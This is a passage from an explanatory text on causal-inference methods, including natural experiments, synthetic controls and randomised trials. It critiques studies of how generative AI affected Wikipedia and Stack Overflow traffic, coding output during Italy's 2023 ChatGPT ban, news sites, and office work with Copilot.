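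For every 10 percentage points more remote hiring, the share of a firm's advertisements that mentioned generative AI in 2023–24 rose by 0.4 points. The increase was 0.7 points when comparing occupations within the same firm. These effects are very large, since the average firm mentioned generative AI in only about 0.1% of advertisements, and they are much larger than in a simple comparison of firms. A small failure of the exclusion restriction could have inflated them, as in the household study, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Advertisements also show what firms look for in new staff, not whether current staff use AI.

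Schubert also finds that the jobs best suited to remote work tend to be the most exposed to generative AI. If remote work also makes adoption more likely, exposure predicts adoption partly because of remote work. Working from home also changes commuting, hours and evenings at the computer, whether or not someone uses a chatbot. Exposure may therefore be like pencil use in the wage regressions, in that it identifies people with a certain kind of job or life.

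Researchers could test for this by checking whether exposure to an older technology, such as spreadsheets or video calls, predicts the same changes in leisure and working hours after 2022. If it did, AI would be an unlikely explanation for those changes. Jiang and colleagues could also let jobs that people can do from home follow their own trend in 2023 and see how much of the 3.75 hours remained.

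## Launches, rollouts and bans as natural experiments

People whose earlier habits overlap with what AI does may differ from others in ways that also change their later behaviour. A launch date set by a company avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any user's circumstances. For example, Google began showing AI Overviews to Americans in May 2024, whether they were in the middle of a dissertation or had just booked a holiday. Economists call such an event a *natural experiment* if it changes some people's access to a tool, but not other people's, for reasons unrelated to what either group was about to do. Regulators' bans and technical failures can also qualify.

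Researchers usually analyse these events with difference-in-differences, using people the event didn't reach as the comparison group. With a single launch date, anything else that happened around the same time biases the estimate unless it affected the comparison group equally. One unusual week hardly matters when households adopt a chatbot over the course of a year. Companies also choose their launch dates for a reason, so a homework assistant launched in September would seem to cause the rise in schoolwork that happens every September.

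A study of a launch also measures a different effect from a study of adopters. Suppose 20 in 100 people would seek out a chatbot, and would then make 8 fewer searches a week. A study of adopters should find −8, the average effect on people who wanted the tool. If a company builds the same chatbot into a page that everybody sees, and the other 80 people each make 1 fewer search a week, the average effect of the launch across all 100 people is −2.4.

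### English Wikipedia and AI Overviews

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) used the American launch of AI Overviews to estimate how many readers Wikipedia lost. Wikipedia publishes many of the same articles in several languages. Google launched Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in the European Union until March 2025, so the German and French versions of an article can show what would have happened to the English one without Overviews.

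The researchers counted visits that reached each article from a search engine, month by month, from December 2023 to December 2024. They kept articles that had a published count in both languages in all five months before the launch. This gave 499,927 English–German pairs and 530,873 English–French pairs. Their model is

E[R_ilm] = exp(α_il + δ_m + β × English_l × Post_m)

R_ilm is the number of search visits to article i in language l in month m. The constants α_il and δ_m work like those in a two-way fixed effects regression, except that δ_m changes visits in both languages by the same percentage. English_l is 1 for the English edition, and Post_m is 1 from May 2024 onwards. The coefficient β is therefore the extra change in English visits compared with the other language, in logs.

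English search visits fell by 5.45% relative to German (margin of error about 3% to 8%) and by 4.82% relative to French (about 2% to 7%). Wikipedia doesn't publish very small counts, so the researchers had to fill in some monthly figures after the launch. They assumed 10 visits for English articles and none for the others, which works against finding an English loss. The opposite assumption gave nearly the same results.

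The large number of articles adds limited certainty because they all depend on one launch. OpenAI released GPT-4o, which free ChatGPT users could also use, in the same week as that launch. German and French speakers had access too, so it distorts the estimate only if English speakers took it up faster. Sport may be a bigger problem. Germany hosted the European football championship in June and July 2024, and Paris hosted the Olympics in July and August. If German and French readers looked up more players and athletes than English readers did, the difference would look like an English loss. The American election in November probably had the opposite effect. Repeating the analysis without articles on sport and politics would show how much these events matter.

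The languages had not moved exactly together before the launch either. The gap between English and German fluctuated in both directions, while English had been gaining on French. If that gain would have continued without the launch, the loss relative to French was about 11% instead of 5%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also applied Rambachan and Roth's sensitivity check. The finding holds if, without the launch, the gap would have moved each month by up to 0.40 times its largest earlier monthly movement for German, or 0.35 times for French. They consider this robust because it allows for eight months of drift in the same direction. But a more natural standard is a multiple of 1, which allows the gap to move as much each month as it did in its largest earlier move, and the result doesn't meet it.

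A third comparison gave a much larger estimate, with English search visits falling by 16.53% relative to 315,054 matched Japanese articles. This comparison stops in July 2024 because Google brought Overviews to Japan in August. Until then only Americans had them, so if Americans made 40% of the English edition's search visits, their visits would have had to fall by about 41% to produce that result, even though Google shows Overviews for only some searches. Something unrelated to AI probably raised Japanese visits or lowered English ones over those three months.

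By the same arithmetic, the German and French estimates understate the effect on people who saw Overviews, because many of English Wikipedia's readers around the world had no access to them in 2024. If 40% of search visits came from people with access, a 5.45% fall overall would mean a fall of about 14% among them. This design can't measure the true share, but a randomised test can record which searches showed an Overview.

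### Why 15% became 5%

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, reported that English Wikipedia had lost about 15% of its traffic. The October 2026 version used a different outcome, period, set of comparison languages and way of measuring change.

| | February 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | All page views, daily | Visits from search engines, monthly |
| Comparison languages | Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Portuguese | German, French |
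| English articles | 52,262 | 499,927 and 530,873 |
| Start of the effect | 22 March 2024, when Google began testing in the US | May 2024, the public launch |
| Change measured in | Number of views | Percentages |
| Main estimate | About −15% | −5.45% and −4.82% |

The switch from views to percentages probably matters most. Before the launch, the average English article in the first version had 1,458 views a day and the average comparison article had 144. If interest in Wikipedia then fell by 5% everywhere for reasons unrelated to AI, the English article would lose 73 views and the comparison article 7. Subtracting the second loss from the first would leave an apparent AI effect of 66 views, or 4.5% of the English article's views.

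The first version contained a warning of this. From the same daily data, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated a fall of 3.5% with a model of percentage changes and 8.1% with a method that gave busy articles more weight. The 3.5% is also roughly consistent with the newer estimates, because page views include people who arrive from links and bookmarks. If search engines sent 70% of readers, a 5% fall in search visits would lower page views by 3.5%.

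Some other results in the first version also depend on raw views. It estimated that articles on culture lost 19.6% of their views and articles on science and technology 7.4%, and that a publisher with Wikipedia's traffic would lose $36 million to $102 million a year in advertising. Both calculations would need to be redone in percentages before anyone relied on the size of the results.

Moving the start date from March to May slightly shrinks the estimate, because the months before May now include several weeks when some Americans already saw Overviews in Google's tests. The tests also weaken one of the paper's checks, which used March 2024 as a false launch date, because some Americans did start seeing Overviews around then. The check found no significant fall.

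### Fewer clicks per search, more visits

*Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, by Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, models ordinary search as filtering out people for whom a site is a poor match, and AI summaries as also giving people useful information before they click. The model predicts that summaries lower a site's click-through rate and the number of pages people open per visit, but that total visits and page views can rise if the summaries show the site to more people.

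Suppose a site appears in 1,000 searches a day, 10% of searchers click on it, and each visitor opens two pages. That makes 100 visits and 200 page views. With AI summaries, the site appears in 1,600 searches, 7% of searchers click, and each visitor opens 1.8 pages. The click-through rate has fallen by 30%, but the site now has 112 visits and about 202 page views. Measuring only click-through would suggest a large loss of traffic even though the site had lost none.

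Duch-Brown and colleagues test these predictions on weekly traffic to many websites, using the different dates on which Google introduced AI features. Staggered dates require an estimator that avoids forbidden comparisons, which use already-treated units as controls.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan count visits, so their estimate already includes any that Wikipedia gained from extra exposure. The estimated losses were larger than the gains, but this may not apply to other sites. Wikipedia mostly answers factual questions, which a summary can do just as well, but it is also among the sites that Overviews cite most often, which may have reduced its loss.

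### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off users in the country until 28 April. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain that the date is useful to researchers because the regulator acted without warning and on privacy grounds, not in response to ChatGPT's effect on productivity or to lobbying by professions that felt threatened. ChatGPT was then four months old and far weaker than today's coding agents, so the episode is now mainly of historical interest.

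In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied about 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France of the code-sharing site GitHub. On the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to publish a release, a finished version of a program that others can install. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

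However, these users published a release on only about 2.4% of days, and the estimated fall was 1.2 percentage points. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, nor did any of the four measures among users without an organisation. Eight independent tests at the usual 5% level have a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false positive.

The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group, and recorded whether each person produced anything on GitHub on a given day. The ban had no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted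 more of their proposed changes. Experienced users closed fewer reported problems, though that result is only marginally significant.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the early version of ChatGPT gave beginners code with faults they could not recognise. They also accept that it may simply have distracted beginners. Their measure of experience is crude, since they class anyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced. They checked two other periods, including the week before Easter 2022, and found no similar pattern.

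Many Italians also found ways round the ban. The 2023 paper compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries, a method explained in the next section. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a connection appear to come from another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and by an average of about 21 points over the week. Use of Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to an anonymous network, rose by about 9%. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout.

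The ban therefore took ChatGPT away from far fewer people than it covered. If 30% of the developers had been using ChatGPT and half of those quickly found a way round the ban, it changed the behaviour of only 15 developers in 100. The 2024 estimate for all developers has a margin of error from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the chance of producing something that day. Dividing by 0.15 gives the effect on those who lost the tool, which could range from roughly a 25% fall to a 60% rise. The finding of "no significant effect" is consistent with ChatGPT having had a large effect on its users.

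Bertomeu and colleagues compared the stock market value of Italian firms in different industries during the ban and concluded that the ban had hurt productivity, according to *A cautionary tale* (2023), a summary from Washington University in St. Louis. But share prices depend on what investors expect over many years, so a fall in April 2023 could reflect fear of a permanent ban or stricter regulation, even if nobody's working day had changed yet.

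### What a short interruption measures

A four-week ban mostly shows how people cope with an interruption. Some postpone work. If a developer waits from Monday until Thursday to publish a release, releases fall and then rise, with no net effect over the month. Others lose a morning setting up a way around the ban, and Kreitmeir and Raschky, in their first paper, considered this the likely cause of the drop in releases. People would not lose this time in a world without ChatGPT.

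The effect of losing AI for a month, as in Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban, can be larger or smaller than the long-run effect. Over several years without AI, people would relearn skills and firms would hire differently, which would reduce the loss. But a firm that had already rebuilt its work around AI would lose more than Italian firms could have lost in 2023, when few had reorganised any of their work.

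Service outages are shorter still. *Generative AI and the stock market*, published by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, describes a study by Lin, Cheng and Zhao of eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. All occurred during US stock market hours and lasted between 18 minutes and four hours. Singapore Management University, where the three work, reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10%. The researchers checked the news to make sure no other services had failed at the same times.

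*GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found a smaller effect among small investors. During outages, their trading volume in each five-minute interval fell by 5.6% and their number of trades by 6.3%. The margin of error puts the fall in volume between about 1% and 10%. The results held up after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and a placebo test showed no effect.

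The two results are hard to reconcile if mainly small investors relied on ChatGPT. If they accounted for a fifth of all trading, a 5.6% fall in their volume would lower the total by only about 1%, and professional traders would have had to cut back by more than 10% to produce the larger figure. That would be surprising in early 2023. With only eight outages, one or two unusual afternoons could account for part of the larger fall. Outages may also be more likely when ChatGPT is busy, and those hours could be unusual on the stock market too.

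Even a precise estimate would show only that people traded less while ChatGPT was down. If they placed the same orders two hours later, the net effect of ChatGPT on a day's trading would be zero. Comparing whole days with and without an outage would help separate lost trades from delayed ones.

Outages are better evidence of dependence. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* analyses Reddit discussions during the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 and describes practical reliance and emotional attachment. People who complain online about an outage are probably among the most dependent users, so the discussions show what kinds of reliance exist but not how common they are.

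### Countries that never had the tool

Differences in availability between countries can last for years, which makes them more useful for studying long-run effects. King's College London's *Fears of Wikipedia's end overblown but challenges remain, warn researchers* reports a comparison of Wikipedia use in languages where ChatGPT was available and languages where it wasn't. Use had not fallen since ChatGPT's release, but it had grown more slowly where ChatGPT was available, so ChatGPT may have kept use lower than it would otherwise have been.

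Such estimates depend on some unusual countries. Kreitmeir and Raschky list China, Eritrea, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Saudi Arabia among those without access to ChatGPT. Several of their governments restrict the internet in other ways, and China has its own chatbots. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 may also have changed what Russian speakers look up. Wikipedia use in these countries' languages could have changed differently from use in other languages even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT.

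Few countries without AI Overviews remain for comparison. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google expanded the feature from seven countries in 2024 to 229 countries and territories by 2025. Until March 2025, researchers could use German Wikipedia as a comparison group without Overviews. They now have almost no untreated language left for estimating how many readers Wikipedia loses to the much-changed Overviews of late 2026.

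## Building a comparison from other units: synthetic controls

Estimates of English Wikipedia's loss to AI Overviews varied widely with the language used for comparison. When an event affects only one site or country, researchers can often defend several comparisons. The *synthetic control* method calculates the comparison instead, by mixing unaffected units to match the affected one's past. Abadie and Gardeazabal introduced it in 2003, in a study of how terrorism affected the economy of the Basque Country.

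### Choosing the weights

The unaffected units are called the *donor pool*. In the standard procedure, which Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains, researchers give each donor a weight. No weight can be negative, and the weights must add up to one. The estimated effect in period t is

effect_t = Y_1t − (w_2 × Y_2t + w_3 × Y_3t + …)

Y_1t is the outcome of the affected (or "treated") unit, and Y_2t, Y_3t and so on are the donors' outcomes, each multiplied by its weight. To find the weights, researchers compare the treated unit with the mix on several characteristics from before the event, usually including earlier values of the outcome. They choose the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

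v_1 × (gap in characteristic 1)² + v_2 × (gap in characteristic 2)² + …

The constants v_1, v_2 and so on are larger for characteristics that predict the outcome better.

In this example, a website has lost visits after a chatbot's launch, and there are two donors.

| Daily visits (thousands) | Before, period 1 | Before, period 2 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated site | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Donor A | 8 | 10 | 11 |
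| Donor B | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Synthetic site (0.6 × A + 0.4 × B) | 10 | 12 | 13 |

Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the treated site's earlier visits exactly. After the launch the synthetic site has 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 16 = 13, so the estimated effect is 9 − 13 = −4.

Ordinary difference-in-differences would also give −4 here, because the two donors moved in parallel with each other and with the treated site before the launch. The weights matter when donors follow different trends. Abadie's main example is the effect of the 1990 German reunification on West German incomes. A simple average of 16 rich countries had followed a different path from West Germany long before 1990. A mix of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) tracked it closely for 30 years. The other 11 countries got no weight, so the list is short enough for readers to judge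 whether each country belongs in it.

The constraints on the weights keep the synthetic unit within the range of the donors, which prevents extrapolation but rules out some studies. For example, no weighted average of smaller search engines can match Google's traffic. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) notes that allowing negative weights, or weights that don't add up to one, may improve the fit for extreme units like this. Abadie suggests comparing growth rates instead of levels in some cases, and not using the method if no mix of donors comes close.

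An exact fit can also be a coincidence. With two earlier periods and hundreds of donors, some mix of donors will almost always match the treated unit. Abadie therefore recommends a long record from before the event and a donor pool limited to units similar to the treated one. He also points out that researchers can calculate and publish the weights before they see any later outcomes, which stops them from trying different donors until they get a result they like.

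### Why 20 donors give a p-value of at least 1/21

To judge whether a gap of −4 could be chance, researchers run placebo tests, repeating the calculation for each donor as if the event had happened to it. A site with erratic traffic will often have a large gap, so Abadie and his co-authors compare ratios, dividing the typical size of a unit's gap after the event by its typical size before. With J donors there are J + 1 ratios, and

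p = (number of ratios at least as large as the treated unit's) / (J + 1)

The treated unit's own ratio always counts, so the numerator of the p-value is at least 1. With 20 donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, even if the site lost all its visitors. If one donor has a larger ratio, the p-value is 2/21, or 9.5%. The German study had 16 donors, so by this formula its p-value could not be below 1/17, or 5.9%. A p-value of 1% would take 99 donors. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) reviews 31 applications of the method and finds that small datasets are very common.

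Adding unsuitable donors to get a smaller p-value would make the estimate worse. The p-value also has its usual meaning only if the event was equally likely to happen to any of the units. That is rarely true, and for German reunification it is hard even to imagine. As Abadie asks, "France would reunify with whom?" Similarly, researchers studied Stack Overflow because ChatGPT is good at answering programmers' questions, not because they had picked it at random from a list of websites. For such studies, the p-value is best read as a measure of how unusual the gap is among the sites compared.

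Two further checks don't depend on the number of donors. Researchers can pretend the event happened earlier and see whether a gap opens before the true date. When Abadie and his co-authors moved German reunification back to 1980, the synthetic country still tracked the real one through the 1980s, and the gap still appeared around 1990. Researchers can also drop, in turn, each donor with a positive weight and re-estimate the effect. If the estimate changes a lot without one donor, something may have happened to that donor.

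### When AI reaches the donors

In the example, suppose the chatbot also took visitors from donor B, which ends up with 11 instead of 16. The synthetic site now has 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 11 = 11, and the estimated effect shrinks from −4 to −2. The treated site lost just as many visitors as before, but the comparison lost some too. In general,

estimate = true effect − weighted average of the effects on the donors

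Here that is −4 − 0.4 × (−5) = −2.

The main danger in using synthetic controls to study AI is that AI may have changed the donors too, since it has reached nearly every website, occupation and country that could serve as one. A close fit before the launch doesn't rule this out, because the donors were still unaffected then. This contamination also weakens the placebo tests, because donors that AI has changed have large gaps of their own, so the treated site no longer looks unusual.

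Abadie advises removing affected units from the donor pool. But the websites most like Stack Overflow are also the ones a chatbot is most likely to replace, and unaffected sites may follow quite different trends. Removing donors also raises the smallest possible p-value. Researchers who keep an affected donor should at least work out the direction of the bias. For example, if reunification diverted investment away from Austria, the German estimate understates the damage to West Germany.

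The bias can also exaggerate an effect, if AI moves the donors in the opposite direction from the treated unit. Suppose researchers want to know whether ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" has led people to say it more often. They build a synthetic "delve" from the past frequency of other words. Synonyms such as "explore" seem natural donors, since people use them in similar conversations. But if speakers now say "delve" where they used to say "explore", the donor falls as the treated word rises. If "delve" goes from 10 uses per million words to 14, and "explore" from 10 to 6, the estimate is +8 when the true effect is +4. Unrelated words avoid this problem but are worse at tracking changes in what people talk about. Words that ChatGPT also favours would bias the estimate downwards.

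### Shocks that a good fit can hide

Even donors that AI hasn't touched can give a misleading comparison if another shock hits them less hard than it hits the treated unit. Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, shows this with the 2012 sanctions on Iran. Two years later, the price of oil fell by more than half. Oil income had averaged 23% of Iran's national output, compared with at most 17% in any of the 19 countries in the donor pool. The synthetic Iran tracked the real one almost perfectly before 2012, even though it depended far less on oil. The difference was nearly invisible while oil prices were rising along with incomes everywhere.

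Standard synthetic controls put Iran's loss of income per person at about 12% in 2012–15 and 8% afterwards. The 12% loss remains after every adjustment for oil, but the later loss disappears after any of them, and Spruk concludes that these donors can't identify the long-run effect. The same problem affects every method that keeps the weights positive and makes them add up to one, including synthetic difference-in-differences, described below.

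Stack Overflow could have such a hidden exposure to the job market. Suppose technology companies lay off programmers in the same winter that a chatbot appears. A mix of shopping, news and video sites could have matched Stack Overflow's traffic for years while hiring was stable, but the mix's traffic wouldn't fall when programmers lost their jobs. The estimated effect of the chatbot would then include the effect of the layoffs. Spruk's remedy is to measure each unit's exposure to the shock separately and choose weights that balance it. For Stack Overflow, that would mean using donor sites with a similar share of programmers among their visitors, and few sites qualify.

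### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, built a synthetic Stack Overflow from daily visits to the world's 1,000 most popular websites, as estimated by the company SimilarWeb. They weighted the sites using LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, instead of Abadie's constraints. By March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow was getting about 1 million (about 12%) fewer visits a day than its synthetic version.

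The synthetic site tracked the real one closely before the release, but the data begin in September 2022. With about 90 days of pre-release data and up to 999 candidate donors, some mix would probably fit well by chance, although LASSO is designed to limit this. Three months of autumn data also don't show how Stack Overflow's traffic usually changes between autumn and spring compared with other sites. This seasonal pattern could be hidden in the same way as Iran's dependence on oil.

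Burtch and colleagues did allow for the seasons when they measured the number of questions posted. For the site's 50 most popular topics, they subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. Questions fell markedly, and fell more on self-contained coding topics such as Python than on topics such as Amazon's cloud services, where a good answer depends on a company's own systems. Posts in Reddit's programming communities showed no decline. Burtch and colleagues attribute this to the stronger social ties on Reddit. Another possible explanation is that new posts about AI offset some losses there.

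*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) uses four comparison sites, chosen according to who could use ChatGPT and for what. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were forums for university-level and research mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT handled poorly at the time. The paper applies ordinary difference-in-differences to weekly posts, including questions and answers, from January 2022 to May 2023.

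Posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites over the six months after ChatGPT's release, with an uncertainty range of about 5% to 24%. The gap widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call this a lower bound, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got access to ChatGPT anyway. If ChatGPT had cut posts on the comparison sites by 5%, the true fall on Stack Overflow by then would have been about 29%.

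Comparing Stack Overflow with its own earlier trend gives a similar figure. Its weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, so a drop from 60,000 to about 56,500 over six months would have been normal. They actually fell to around 40,000, which is 29% below the expected level.

| | Burtch and colleagues | Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Visits; questions posted | Questions and answers posted |
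| Comparison | Mix of popular websites; the same months a year earlier | Russian, Chinese and two mathematics forums |
| Main result | Visits down about 12% by March 2023 | Posts down 15% on average, 25% after six months |
| Main weakness | Three months of earlier data; many possible donors | Only four comparison sites, which ChatGPT also reached |

The two studies differ on who left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts posting questions rose after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that newer users stopped posting. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts by first-time posters fell least, by about 8%, while posts by people with 1 to 100 earlier posts fell by more than a fifth. Both could be right, because someone can hold an account for years before posting. The studies also use different comparisons, so a rise in beginners' posts the previous winter would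 affect only the first study.

By May 2024 the site had about 30,000 posts a week, half as many as two years earlier. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not extend their estimate to this period. By then better models were available in Russia and China, including ones that anyone could download, and AI had improved at mathematics, so none of their four comparison sites was still a valid counterfactual. The fall is much larger than any effect they had estimated, but the share due to AI is unknown.

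These studies also don't show where the programmers went. Someone who no longer posts may be asking ChatGPT, using a coding assistant, or finding the answer in an old thread. The 2023 Stack Overflow Developer Survey suggests that some had moved to ChatGPT, because ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute weekly than otherwise similar developers. The difference is small, but the survey recruited people through Stack Overflow and so missed many who had left. A quarter fewer posts also doesn't mean that programmers sought a quarter less help. A developer who used to post one question a month and now asks a chatbot 50 questions a month instead has stopped posting, but may well spend more time seeking help than before.

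### Combining the two methods

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) combines synthetic controls with difference-in-differences. It also weights the donors, but their weighted average only has to run parallel to the treated unit and can be at a different level.

Suppose the treated site in the earlier example were larger, with 20 and 22 thousand visits in the two periods before the chatbot and 19 thousand after. No mix of donors A and B can reach 20 thousand, so an ordinary synthetic control would put all the weight on B, the larger one. Comparing 19 thousand with B's 16 thousand would then give an estimated gain of 3 thousand visits from the chatbot. A researcher following Abadie's advice would notice the poor fit and stop. Synthetic difference-in-differences can still use the 0.6 and 0.4 mix. That mix was 10 thousand visits below the treated site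 in both earlier periods and 6 thousand below afterwards, so the estimated effect is a loss of 4 thousand visits.

The method also weights the periods before the event, giving more weight to those in which the donors' outcomes best predict their outcomes afterwards. *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024), which applies the method to GitHub Copilot, describes these weights as larger for periods closer to the event, which is often but not always true. For example, if a chatbot launched in December, the previous winter could get more weight than the autumn just before the launch.

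| | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on comparison units | Equal | Match the treated unit's earlier level and path | Match its earlier path |
| Weights on earlier periods | Equal | None; earlier periods only help to choose the donors' weights | Favour periods that predict the later ones |
| Best suited to | Many treated units and plausible parallel trends | One or a few treated units, a long record and a close fit | Trends that aren't parallel, or a treated unit outside the donors' range |

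Arkhangelsky and colleagues compare the three methods on a well-known case, California's 1989 tobacco tax. The estimated reduction in cigarette consumption is 27.4 packs per person a year with difference-in-differences, 19.8 with synthetic control and 13.4 with their own method. The difference-in-differences estimate is suspect because Californians were cutting back faster than people elsewhere before the tax. Arkhangelsky and colleagues argue that their estimate is often more credible than synthetic control's when the two differ. But their estimate has a standard error of 7.6, so its margin of error just includes zero. The gap between 19.8 and 13.4 is also smaller than either estimate's standard error.

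Synthetic control is the better choice when the level of the outcome affects its growth. A site with 20 million visitors may grow more slowly than one with 2 million because it has fewer people left to attract. A mix of small, fast-growing sites whose trend happened to run parallel to the large site's for a year would therefore be a poor guide to its growth the next year. If AI has also affected the donor sites, all three methods are biased.

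### News sites

In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2026) used synthetic difference-in-differences to study 30 large newspaper websites, with the 100 most visited retail sites as donors. In the February 2026 version, they identified three dates when news traffic dropped suddenly: April 2023, November 2023 and August 2024. They compared the six months before and after each date and found that traffic fell significantly relative to retail sites only after August 2024, by about 13%. Ordinary difference-in-differences gave an estimated fall of about 8%.

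This is weak evidence about AI. The researchers chose the dates because news traffic fell then, so a before-and-after comparison was likely to find a fall. Christmas shopping also raises visits to retail sites in the six months after August 2024 but not in the six months before, and no weighting of the months from February to August can correct for this. AI Overviews had launched in America three months before August 2024. If they had caused the fall, visits from Google should have dropped, but those visits stayed stable, and most of the decline was in people going directly to the newspapers' sites.

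Zhao and Berman also studied what happened when publishers tried to block AI companies. A website can ask automated programs, called crawlers, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, though crawlers can ignore it. Of the 30 newspapers, 24 eventually blocked AI crawlers, starting in mid-2023. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, Zhao and Berman estimated that total visits fell by about 10% in the 12 weeks after blocking, with a margin of error from 2% to 17%. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. In an April 2026 revision, they estimated a smaller early fall of about 7% within six weeks.

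SimilarWeb's traffic figures may include visits by crawlers, which blocking would reduce even if no reader left. Zhao and Berman therefore repeated the analysis with Comscore's household panel. The estimate was again about 10%, but too imprecise to rule out zero. With synthetic difference-in-differences, it shrank to about 3%.

A real loss of readers on this scale is hard to explain. Zhao and Berman report that chatbots sent websites little traffic until late 2025, so newspapers could not have lost many referrals by blocking them in 2023. They suggest that blocked papers may have lost publicity when chatbots stopped mentioning them, but it would be surprising if that reduced visits by a tenth within 12 weeks. Publishers may also have changed something else when they blocked crawlers. For 19 of the 24, the robots.txt file had no other changes around that time, but the file wouldn't show a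 new paywall price or a smaller marketing budget.

Even an accurate estimate would only compare the blocking newspapers with the others, and readers can move between the two groups. If a chatbot that can't cite one newspaper cites its rival instead, the first might lose 5% of its visits and the second gain 5%. The estimated effect of blocking would then be a loss of about 10%, even though people were reading as much news as before.

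## Randomly giving or removing AI

The designs so far all need people, websites or countries that resemble AI's users but that AI hasn't affected. Offering an AI tool by lottery avoids having to find them, but people can still refuse to take part, drop out or use other AI tools. A study of a few weeks can also miss changes that take years.

### Copilot in 66 firms

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave a random half of 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant inside Outlook, Word and the meeting software Teams. The experiment ran between September 2023 and October 2024, and the researchers asked each firm to keep to the random assignment for six months. Microsoft's software recorded what the workers did but not what they wrote. Three of the four researchers work for Microsoft.

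In the latest version of Dillon and colleagues' paper, the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the experiment spent about two fewer hours a week on email because of it. The average before the experiment was 11.7 hours. These users also worked less outside regular hours. The researchers detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks.

The May 2025 version estimated the saving at 3.6 hours for regular users. Much of the gap between the two figures comes from differences in who counts as a user.

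| Version and period | Who counts as a user | Share of licence holders | Fewer email hours a week, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, whole experiment | Everyone with a licence (the ITT) | 100% | 1.3 |
| May 2025, whole experiment | Anyone who used it at least once | About 90% | About 1.4 |
| May 2025, whole experiment | Anyone who used it in at least half the weeks | About 36% | 3.6 |
| Latest, second half | Anyone who used it | 80% | About 2 |

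The first three rows divide the same total saving among different numbers of people. The 1.4 and the 36% are calculated from the published estimates. The 3.6 hours figure is right only if people who used Copilot occasionally saved no time. If these occasional users, 54 in every 100 workers, saved half an hour each, they account for 0.27 of the 1.3 hours, and the regular users saved about 2.8 hours each.

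The logs count email time in sessions, which end when more than 15 minutes pass between messages. Someone who opens a message every ten minutes all morning therefore appears to spend the whole morning on email, while someone who reads the same messages in one go appears to spend a few minutes. Copilot users grouped their email into fewer sessions, so part of the measured saving may be time they were already spending on other work between messages.

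The logs also don't show how workers used the time they saved. Time in meetings and in Word hardly changed, and workers replied to about as many email conversations as before. Regular users gained about four hours a week of what the researchers call concentration time, but this means any stretch of at least half an hour in the working day without email, so it can include coffee breaks as well as work on a report.

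An average near zero can also hide real changes. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that meeting time fell significantly at as many firms as it rose.

The share of licence holders using Copilot in a given week fell from 55% in the first weeks to about 37% in the last two months. But time spent on email fell in the first month and stayed down, so the saving did not depend on Copilot being new.

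### Hiding AI Overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, removed AI from some people's Google searches, and most of them didn't notice. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a website that finds paid research participants, and had them install a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 374 people chosen at random, the extension deleted AI Overviews from Google's results and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension sent the searches of the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

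| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google had an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, where Google had no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 |
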